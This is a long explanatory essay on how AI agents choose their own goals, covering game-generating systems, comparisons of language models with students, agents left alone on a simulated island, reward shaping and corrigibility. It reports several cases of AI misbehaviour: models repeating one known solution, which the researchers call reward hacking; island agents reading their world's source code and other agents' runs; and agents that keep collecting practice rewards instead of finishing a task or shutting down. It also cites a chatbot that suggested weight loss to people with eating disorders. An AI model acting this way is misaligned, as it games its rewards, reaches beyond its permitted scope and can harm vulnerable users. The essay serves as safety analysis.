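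| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* |
| Helpful for learning the environment | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Difficult | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |

Most of the matched games called for noticeably different actions from their human counterparts, so they were not mere copies. The failure to find a difference does not show that none exists, however, because the raters often disagreed with one another and the 95% interval for the first human-likeness figure runs from about −0.34 to 0.74.

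The generator did worse in categories with no human game to match. In one unmatched game, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands in the bin. The parts make sense individually but don't fit together. Raters found games that scored higher on the learned formula more fun and more human-like but less creative, so a machine that selects for typical human goals will tend to produce ordinary ones.

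### The menu and the choice

The generator creates goals, whereas the selection rules in earlier sections choose among them. Learning progress ranks goals that an agent can already describe. Even MAGELLAN, which can estimate progress on goals the agent has never tried, needs something else to supply those goals.

Writing a rule that covers every possible goal doesn't solve the problem either, because there can be too many goals to compare. A grid of 64 buttons, each on or off, has 2⁶⁴ patterns, and a computer scoring a billion per second would need about 585 years to score them all. Someone who decides to draw a smiling face has thought of only a few possibilities, using what they know about faces, symmetry and what might be fun.

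Creating good goals involves some selection. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025) proposes that people who invent games suggest one, imagine playing it, and revise it. They judge the idea before anyone has played the game, when there is no progress to measure. Davidson and colleagues left curiosity, learning progress and empowerment out of their scoring formula, and suggest that future systems could add them. An agent could then use one method to propose goals and another to rank them, and a fault in either could leave it with poor goals.

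Who writes the list of goals also affects safety. An operator can leave guessing colleagues' passwords off a maintenance agent's list, but an agent that writes its own list might include it, and choosing goals by learning progress would not remove it. Scoring programs don't prevent this either, because a program can score password guessing as precisely as throws into a bin.

### Should an AI agent invent useless goals?

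Experiments with Absolute Zero showed that inventing varied goals can help a machine learn. But all of that model's exercises served training, so they don't show that an agent would benefit from an idle goal, such as making tests pass in 1970.

There is still a reasonable case for allowing some idle goals. Nobody can tell in advance which odd project will expose a hidden fault, and an agent that had to justify every project by its expected usefulness would never try the 1970 clock. This supports letting the agent pursue goals with no known use, but not letting it value them for their own sake. They would then be final goals, and the agent would keep pursuing them after they stopped producing ideas.

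A child who takes the spiral uses their own effort, usually with an adult nearby, whereas an agent spends its operator's money and may be working on something other people rely on. Chu and Schulz's examples of play include sticking crayons into a vent, which is a small problem at home but could be a large one in a data centre. An agent should therefore play only in a disposable copy of the library, without network access or real passwords, and with a fixed limit on computing time.

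An agent pursuing a goal it invented in play should also be able to stop at once. People find this hard. In Chu's thesis, adults and children stuck with goals they had chosen even when easier ones were available. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that such persistence can be useful because it saves mental effort, protects a plan from interference and keeps people motivated while rewards are out of reach. An agent working on a long repair may need some of this persistence, but an agent pursuing a whim should be easy to interrupt, since its operator might need help with a broken library.

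If Chu and colleagues are right that ideas can outlast the goals that led to them, the agent loses little by dropping its goal involving 1970. It can still report that the unstable test fails at midnight, and the operator can then judge the repair like any other proposed change.

Engineers could measure whether an agent's play is worth the computing time it uses. They could give two copies of an agent the same amount of computing time, let one use a tenth of it on goals it invents while the other practises useful tasks throughout, and then compare how well the two repair faults that neither has seen before. If the copy that played did no better, the operator would have no reason to set aside computing time for play.

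## What language-model agents choose when the choice is theirs

Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about what excites and bores people. If a model has learned those judgements, engineers could ask it which goals are interesting without having to define interest. *OMNI* proposes this because formulas for interest often go wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty can keep producing solutions that differ only superficially.

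### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

OMNI weights tasks by learning progress but gives less weight to any that a language model judges boring, given what the agent already does well. The test used a version of Crafter in which the agent did not need to stay alive. It mixed 15 tasks from the original game with 90 dull variations, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed.

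Agents that picked tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 original tasks, where learning meant succeeding at least a fifth of the time. Agents that chose tasks by learning progress alone learned 9, and agents that also used the language model's judgement learned 14. They also learned more of the dull tasks (about 68, against 46), probably because making many tools requires collecting a lot of wood.

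The filter clearly stops an agent from wasting time on near-repeats. It is less clear that the model shares people's interests, because the researchers decided which tasks counted as interesting and prompted the model for "interestingly different" skills. Rejecting near-repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood after collecting six, also takes little judgment about what is interesting.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks. Their system repeats the following steps for a simulated robot:

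1. It picks a past task at random, retrieves similar ones, including failures, and asks a language model for a new task that is interesting and within the robot's reach.
2. A language model writes the program for the task, including the simulated surroundings, the reward and a separate check for success. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to fix it.
3. Another query compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is dull.
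4. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has completed.
5. The system stores the task as a success, or makes it easier to learn and tries again. After several failures it stores the task as failed.

In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed on an obstacle course, the system proposed one with fewer obstacles. In longer runs without training, where the researchers assumed the robot would succeed at every task, the system produced more varied tasks than a version with no request for interesting ones.

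Faldor and colleagues also counted how many new, learnable and interesting tasks each version solved, and the full system solved the most. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, which gave an advantage to a system that uses one to choose them. In a study, fifty people judged whether the robot had succeeded and agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time, but the study didn't test whether people found the tasks interesting.

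### Five models and 175 students

Gaia Molinaro and three colleagues compared models directly with people in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Molinaro had led the alchemy experiment, in which 175 students chose which potions to brew. In 2026 the group had five models play a text version of the game 50 times each, with the same free turns and surprise test that the students had.

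The researchers measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy,

H = −(sum of p × ln p over the six potions)

where p is the share of free turns spent on a potion. H is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. The table gives averages.

| Player | Success on free turns | Test score | Chose the same potion again | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Entropy |
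|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its average test score was 22%, exactly what a player would score by knowing a single two-ingredient recipe and guessing the others at random. A few students played similarly, but this was normal for GPT-5 and Qwen3.

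The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. That label seems a bit harsh, since the instructions described a game about creating potions and didn't mention learning, which makes filling the flask every time a reasonable way to play. Still, most of the students tried to learn the recipes, though nobody told them to either.

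In each of its 50 games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list more often than any other, and it usually failed to brew that potion. It chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time. Random choices would give 67%, because four of the six potions had two ingredients, so the 62% isn't good evidence that it preferred easy goals. GPT-5 and Qwen3 strongly favoured the easier potions. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to behave like a person, switched potions more often than people did and learned very little.

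Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Like the students, it sometimes worked through all six potions in a regular cycle, and it repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as they did. It also learned nearly every recipe. But its scores varied less between games than the students' did between people, and it seldom tried ingredients in the order they were listed, a common strategy among the students. When the researchers combined all their measures of goal choice, every model, including Gemini, differed more from the student most like it than students typically differed from one another.

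Asking three of the models to reason in up to 100 words before each choice made them more successful but not much more like people. GPT-5 succeeded on 99% of its free turns, and its entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.04, but its test score rose only to 32%. Reasoning had a larger effect on Qwen3, which repeated a potion on 69% of turns, down from 94% but still well above the students' 54%. Telling the models that they were university students in a study for course credit hardly changed GPT-5 or Qwen3. It made Gemini less like the students in one respect, because it led Gemini to go through the full cycle of potions about ten times per game, compared with twice for the students.

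The differences also remained when the researchers renamed the potions as acrobatic moves or used nonsense words, although Claude succeeded much more often with the acrobatic moves. GPT-5.4, a later model, played the students' version through a web browser. It succeeded on only 27% of its free turns and often repeated a choice that had already failed. The researchers acknowledge that newer models may behave differently and will need new tests.

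They also point out that matching people isn't always desirable. In another game they gave the models, players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish and lose the contents of a net if they switch to a different animal. People tend to stick with their first choice even after switching becomes the better option. GPT-5 showed this tendency even more strongly, and Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Gemini showed it about as much as people did, possibly because it was trained on the original data, which were public. An engineer would have no reason to copy this tendency. The researchers worry that people will use models as stand-ins for human choice without checking how the two differ.

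Judging what other people would find interesting, as OMNI requires, is a different task from choosing for oneself, so these results don't refute OMNI. A film critic can predict which films will be popular and still watch something else. OMNI's instructions also call for variety, while the alchemy instructions leave the purpose open. But the results matter for an agent that has to choose its own work. A maintenance agent that behaved as GPT-5 did in the alchemy game might fix formatting errors all week, and one that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 might keep failing at whatever came first on its list. An operator would see a high success rate from the formatting fixes and might not notice for some time that the agent had learned nothing else.

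### Thirty hours on an island

The alchemy game offered six goals, but an agent without such a list has to invent its own. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen coding agents, each an instance of Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island. They left each agent alone on its own copy of the island for thirty hours.

The island had hills and raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the objects' positions as text and could walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. Every hour the researchers cleared the agent's working context and reset the island. The agent kept only the files in its workspace, including a log of what it had done and a file of techniques and facts.

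The agents divided their time differently among stacking towers, climbing, laying out patterns, inventing sports and running experiments. One spent its fourth hour spelling its name in cubes and later used the rock as a bowling ball. After it threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Another never went onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground. Some agents also rested, doing nothing except answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

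Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play that they drew from theories of human and animal play:

- **Self-imposed rules:** One agent put eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation:** The agent that made pictures drew a figure in each of 25 sessions in a row, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat to go with the anchor.
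- **Make-believe:** One agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, went to stand where the hour hand would be.
- **Activity for its own sake:** An agent that had recorded fifty rounds of juggling worked out that they had happened too fast for the block to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

A language model that scored the transcripts gave Opus 4.7 about five times as many points for each sign as it gave Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. But the points were totals across episodes, so an agent could score higher just by doing more.

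The hopping and the clock look a lot like a child's play. Cloos and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. The fourth sign is the hardest to establish from behaviour. A model trained on human writing has read about bowling, sundials and people stranded on islands, so it could behave this way by continuing a familiar kind of story. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned things about an island that didn't exist when the model was trained. This argument is persuasive for the agents' skills but less so for the memorial to the ring.

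### Useful discoveries and false beliefs

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents an hour for each of four tasks and compared them with thirteen new agents that ran the same model with empty memory files.

| Task | Agents with thirty hours' experience | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
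| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar | Similar |

To find out whether the notes were responsible, the researchers edited them. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Another agent had noted that a block flies much higher if thrown mid-jump. The agent got a block onto the Spire in about a minute with this note and in 19 minutes without it. But it got more objects onto the Spire without the note, apparently by carrying them up and placing them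 there.

The researchers hadn't known that a jumping throw would work. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had added the effect unasked when it wrote the island's code. The discovery is a good argument for letting agents explore systems whose owners think they understand them, as most owners of large software libraries do.

The notes could also do harm. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to build towers and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller when the researchers deleted that note. The agent that never climbed had written that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, marked this as verified, and advised its future self that "Climbing is a dead end". It followed this advice for the rest of its stay and through the later tests. Self-directed learning makes this kind of error hard to correct, because an agent that believes an activity is impossible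 will stop choosing it and never collect evidence that it is wrong. If the maintenance agent wrote that the unstable test couldn't be fixed, it might never try again.

The comparison with fresh agents shows that experience helped, but not that choosing one's own activities is a good way to get it. Testing that would have required a third group that spent thirty hours on assigned exercises. The memory edits are stronger evidence about cause, but the researchers edited the memories of only three agents, which they had selected, and ran each version five times on each task.

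### How much came from the prompt?

In the main experiment, each agent's instructions included a personality file with the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and a statement that the agent loved exploring and learning new things. Exploration was therefore close to an assigned goal, and an agent merely following instructions would have explored too.

Cloos and colleagues checked this by running five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is decent evidence that Opus 4.7 will build, climb and draw without being told it is curious. But five runs could miss a moderate difference, and the comparison covered the kinds of activity the agents recorded, not how playful they were.

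The shorter prompt also left other influences on the agent in place. The memory files still came with instructions for recording techniques and knowledge, which suggest that the agent should acquire some. Whenever an agent stopped, it still received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers had also introduced hourly resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in loops of doing nothing. The thirty hours of varied activity were therefore partly a result of the resets.

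The model seems to have mattered more than the personality. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even though they had the full description of a curious, easily bored explorer. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. These agents also ran in different coding assistants, so the software around the model may explain some of the gap. Even so, the description apparently wasn't enough to make the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents try a wide range of activities, and the third model apparently didn't need it.

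### Agents with no task

Models differed even more sharply in an earlier experiment, reported in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025). Six models each had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent could think, store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered. It ended the cycle by writing a note to itself, which opened the next cycle. The prompt included "You have no external task and can do what you want".

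Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In some, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In others, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the rest it wrote philosophy about what it was.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
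| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent read about how ants find routes, designed an algorithm that marks bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it reasoned through the code instead and listed four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead and recorded the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and applied the puzzle to itself.

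Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a strong bias from training towards completing tasks, so they create a task when they have none. This would also fit GPT-5's play in the alchemy game, where it found a potion it could complete and brewed it over and over. But when GPT-5 had no menu of options, it designed artefacts and a system for organising knowledge. A model's narrow range of choices in one setting is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another.

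The consistency within models is striking but easy to overstate. Each model had only three runs, and Szeider set most of the models to behave with little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike. The prompt also called the agent "designed for continuous exploration", but the agent had hardly anything to explore apart from its own notes and the operator's replies. The island agents, by contrast, had blocks and built things with them. So it isn't surprising that Szeider's agents studied themselves in 11 of the 18 runs.

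The agents' accounts of themselves do little to explain these choices. Szeider asked all six models to rate, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience there was behind each run. The same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. An agent's statement that it finds something fascinating may help predict what it will do next, but it is weak evidence of why.

### When an attractive goal costs someone else

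Like the experiments with adults and children, these three studies never included a tempting goal that would hurt someone, so they can't show whether an agent would give up such a goal. The island agents were alone and the hourly reset undid whatever they broke, while Szeider's agents could only write.

The few hints about whether such agents behave safely are mixed. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended. This is mildly reassuring given the argument that agents with almost any goal will seek power, although these agents had little reason to seek it during ten cycles of writing notes. On the island, early agents had fewer restrictions, and some read the source code of their world or came across other agents' runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and began taking notes on what it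 was testing. The researchers describe no rule against any of this, and they responded by isolating each agent. But an agent that explored a company's computers in the same way could easily read files it shouldn't.

A goal that sounds harmless can be wrong for a particular person. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans'* cites a case from outside the laboratory, in which the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States suspended its chatbot Tessa after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Losing weight is among the most common goals people set themselves, so a system that had learned what people typically want might well propose it, but it was a bad goal for these users because of their eating disorders.

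The island would be a good place to test whether agents take people into account, because its software already supports several characters in one world, with a chat channel. A person could control a second character and start building a tower. The agent would still be free to do as it liked, but would need more cubes to build higher. In one version the extra cubes would lie loose on the ground. In another they would be part of the person's tower, and in a third the person would also have said in the chat that they wanted to keep the tower. An agent that took the cubes equally often in all three would be ignoring the person. If it left them alone only in the third, it would be responding to requests but not working out that people mind losing what they have built.

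The researchers would have to compare each agent's behaviour with what it did when the cubes were loose. Otherwise the GPT-5.5 agents would seem the most considerate just because they hardly ever built towers.

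## Keeping self-set subgoals subordinate to the assigned goal

Suppose the maintenance agent is learning to use a profiler only because slow code keeps causing timeouts. If a colleague fixes the timeouts first, the agent should stop learning the profiler. People usually manage this without trying. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that they rarely go to a shop for chocolate when they know it has none.

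The operator could check whether the agent does the same by telling it, halfway through its practice, that the slow code is gone. The agent may still have a good reason to carry on, such as expecting more slow code next month, so the operator could then add that the company will retire all its software on Friday. If the agent keeps studying profilers after that, it no longer treats them as a means to a reliable library.

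### The limits that come with a subgoal

A true subgoal also limits how an agent pursues it. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued this in 2025 with the example of a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if the baker runs out of cocoa powder, fetching more is only a subgoal, and wrecking the kitchen on the way to the shop would defeat the purpose because the cake also needs the oven, eggs and milk.

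The argument then moves to a restaurant and becomes more ambitious:

1. A subgoal is one of several steps towards a larger goal, so an agent that ruins the other steps fails by its own standard.
2. A chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, and so has a reason to protect tools and ingredients in general.
3. Several chefs share the kitchen. Each has a reason to act predictably and to leave the eggs where the others will look for them.
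4. Most dishes need clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed will keep these available to colleagues instead of hoarding them.
5. An agent that protected such widely useful things everywhere would seldom get in anyone's way, whatever they wanted. Engineers might therefore be able to leave out the final goal and build an agent whose every goal has the limits of a subgoal.

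Wentworth and Lorell hope such an agent would be corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down. The first two steps are convincing, and they suit the maintenance agent well. If it wants the profiler only for reliability, it has no reason to practise in a way that crashes the library.

Critics objected to the later steps. One argued that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, which has little to do with whether their goals are subgoals. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef devoted to the restaurant might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, the limits the maintenance agent inherits from its assigned goal protect the library but don't stop the agent from guessing a colleague's password to speed up a repair.

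The same critic expected an agent with no final goal to fill the world with batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that it would build them only where they didn't obstruct other goals, and would leave them available for others to use. But someone still has to decide whose goals count. Another commenter described friends who played loud music on a camping trip, far from any other people. They obstructed nobody's goals, unless the animals sleeping in the trees counted.

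Some good plans also obstruct other goals for a while. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, which stops every chef from cooking, and police often have to stop people from doing what they want. The critic who had warned about batteries and robots thought that strict limits would either prevent an agent from acting or leave loopholes, and preferred an agent that asks the person in charge when an action looks unusually hard to undo. This seems the more practical safeguard for an agent with an operator. However, the participants argued only from examples, and none reported building such an agent.

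Even a subgoal that stays subordinate can be dangerous. The power-seeking theorems suggest that access and resources help with many final goals, and Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains why engineers can't just remove such subgoals. Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that certain conditions must hold if an end is to be achieved. Once designers give a system a long-term end, it will tend to seek whatever that end requires. Fourie concludes that people should manage these tendencies instead of treating them as faults to eliminate. For example, an agent that repairs a live library needs some access to it, so the operator could grant access for one repair and then withdraw it.

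### When practice pays better than the task

An intrinsic reward can break the link between a subgoal and the goal it serves. Suppose engineers train an agent to maximise

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Each day the agent either practises in a sandbox or attempts a repair. It gets one attempt, which ends the job. The attempt succeeds half the time without practice and 90% of the time after one day of practice, and further practice makes no difference. A successful repair is worth 10, a day of practice earns an intrinsic reward of 1, and each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%.

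When β is 0, attempting the repair at once is worth 5 on average. Practising for one day first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and practising for two days is worth 7.3. The best plan is to practise for one day and then do the repair, so practice is an ordinary subgoal here.

After that first day, the agent can attempt the repair for an average of 9, or practise again and attempt it tomorrow for β + 8.1. If β is above 0.9, practising again is better, and since the agent faces the same choice every day, it never attempts the repair.

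| β | One day of practice, then the repair | Ten days of practice, then the repair | Practice forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 16.2 | 20.0 |

The change is abrupt. At β = 0.89 the best policy finishes the job on the second day, and at 0.91 it never does. An operator who watched only the first day would see no difference between the two policies.

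A bonus that fades does less damage. If the intrinsic reward for the Nth day of practice is 1/√N, an agent with β = 3 practises for eleven days and then attempts the repair, so the bonus delays the task but doesn't replace it. This works only if nothing renews the bonus, and random log identifiers can renew novelty indefinitely.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small a misplaced reward can be and still cause misalignment. In its example, an agent cycles through a waiting state, a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a reward of M. Each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε. If M is 100 and ε is 1%, an agent that always tries to move on earns an average of about 0.97 per step.

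Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the preparatory step a reward of 5, a twentieth of what the goal is worth. Under this mistaken reward, an agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that keeps reaching the goal collects about 1. So the agent stays, and by the designers' real standard it loses 1 on every step, the worst possible result in this example. With these numbers, even a mistaken reward of 1 would be enough to make it stay.

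The example is so sensitive because the agent can't reach the goal often but can repeat the preparatory step as often as it chooses. Both conditions are common in maintenance work, where serious faults are rare and an agent can practise at any hour. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for this three-state example, but they also describe similar failures in trained agents. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. Agents trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

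People's own judgements can introduce the same error. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she loves vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method for learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen later. If engineers trained an agent on operators' preferences between subgoals, it might learn to value writing tests even for code that nobody would run again.

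The error could also interfere with an agent's shutdown. An agent rewarded for each step towards shutdown, such as saving its work, has a reason to repeat those steps and never switch off.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The simplest remedy is to reduce β until the problem disappears. In the repair example any value below 0.9 would do, but with a real task nobody knows the threshold in advance, and a very small bonus may be too weak to encourage exploration. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that is safe at any size. The designers assign a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives

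γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that applies to the task reward. In the repair example γ is 0.9. Suppose Φ is 0 before the agent has practised, 10 afterwards, and 0 again once the job is over. The first day of practice then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each further day earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and attempting the repair after practice earns 0 − 10 = −10.

An agent that practises for one day and then attempts the repair gets a total bonus of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An agent that practises forever gets 9 minus discounted penalties that add up to 9, so its total bonus is also 0. The bonus gives the agent an immediate reason to try practising but doesn't change the value of any complete plan, so one day of practice followed by the repair remains the best plan however large β is.

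The general proof is similar. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding the bonus changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, whichever action was best before is still best.

Designers can build potentials out of subgoals, for instance by raising Φ with each subgoal the agent has completed. The agent loses the bonus if it undoes a subgoal, so it can't gain extra reward by completing the same one repeatedly. A potential based on distance would have corrected the cyclist's behaviour in a similar way, because riding away from the destination would have lost the reward gained by riding towards it. Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless designers know more about the environment, any bonus without this form may change which behaviour is best.

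Ordinary novelty and progress bonuses don't have this form. The novelty bonus 1/√N is positive on every visit, and the agent loses no reward by leaving, so walking round a loop produces a net gain. The bonus also depends on how often the agent has visited a situation before, whereas Φ(s) depends only on the situation. Learning progress depends on how the agent's success rate has changed over many attempts, which can't be calculated from a single move from s to s′. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that intrinsic rewards may therefore change the best policy, but reports that in many experiments they still helped agents explore and learn better policies.

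Lidayan and colleagues handled the dependence on history by defining the potential over the agent's whole past experience. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) instead converts an existing bonus. The agent collects its novelty or curiosity reward as usual until the last step of an episode, when it loses everything it has collected. Every course of action therefore ends with the same total bonus, so the bonus can't affect which one is best. The method requires that the reward at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later, which is true of most intrinsic rewards. In two small simulated environments, it stopped agents from settling on inferior behaviour and sometimes sped up their training.

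This conversion works only if the episode ends. In the repair example, an agent that practises forever never reaches the last step, where the bonus is subtracted. The operator would have to set a deadline.

Long episodes also cause trouble, because the final deduction has to cancel much earlier rewards that were discounted less. If γ is 0.99 and the agent collects a reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, the deduction on the final step has to be more than two million. A learner could easily have trouble with a number that size, or fail to connect it with what it did hundreds of steps before.

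The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which an agent may not have learned yet. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which extends the method, states that an agent can't exploit the converted bonus once it has converged to an optimal policy. An agent that is still learning might practise for weeks before it discovers the deduction. Marklund and colleagues cite a warning from research on the "optimal advantage", a related reward that measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In theory this reward preserves the best policy, but when Knox and colleagues used approximations of it, their agents did poorly in a set of test environments.

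Even a perfect guarantee preserves only the task reward that the engineers wrote. If deleting a test's contents earns the reward for repairing it, a well-shaped bonus may help the agent discover that sooner. Shaping is also of little use for a language-model agent that writes its subgoals in sentences as it works, with no numerical reward for each step. The operator could ask such an agent to record a reason and a stopping condition with every subgoal, such as "learn the profiler until the timeouts stop, or until Friday". This would make it easier to notice when the reason for a subgoal no longer applies.

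### Motives that outlive their purpose

People's means can become ends too. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy, meaning that a motive can outlast the purpose that produced it. One of his examples is a man who became a sailor to earn a living and still longs for the sea after growing rich on land. Another is a miser who keeps collecting money he will never use.

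These examples are familiar but hard to interpret, because the sailor may miss something he always enjoyed, such as the company or the adventure. Experiments on habits are better controlled. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then pairing the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill. Rats that had earned 100 pellets then pressed less, while those that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

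The evidence in people is weaker. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that people who practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill, while people with one day of practice cut back. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to create such habits.

Habits are also narrower than what Allport had in mind. A rat that presses a lever for a pellet it no longer wants may not value lever-pressing itself, whereas the sailor values the sea and will look for new ways to get to it. An agent that repeats a profiler exercise because of an old line in its notes is like the rat, and the operator can stop it by deleting the line. An agent that keeps finding new reasons to study profilers is more like the sailor and would be much harder to correct.

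Evolution gives a larger example of a means that became an end. Hunger and sexual desire helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but people now use birth control and eat more than is good for them. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests that much of what people value exists because humans stopped serving evolution's "purpose". Art, justice and deep intellectual work would look like waste to anyone who cared only about the number of descendants. That result is good for humans, but an operator whose agent developed its own purposes would be in evolution's position, because the agent could pursue them instead of the assigned goal.

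### Does creativity cost control?

Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how open-ended systems differ from ordinary training, in which designers specify the result they want and optimise for it. In an open-ended system, designers set up incentives and surroundings that they hope will eventually produce good results, much as a government regulates an economy without designing its products. The agents that emerge may develop drives of their own. The designers may therefore fail to get what they want because they chose the wrong incentives, or because an agent learned something other than what the incentives were meant to teach.

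Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that both want to invent one particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on. The free society will probably invent more, including better weapons, while the controlled one may never invent what it wanted. Real attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether designers can have both creativity and control, and offer few confident recommendations.

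Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026; first posted in 2025) take a firmer line in *Position*. They argue that open-ended AI trades control for creativity, so safety research must come before deployment. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are novel to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Novelty here means that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at some date, there will always be later products that are harder to predict than earlier ones. A safety check made on that date therefore can't be relied on to cover later products.

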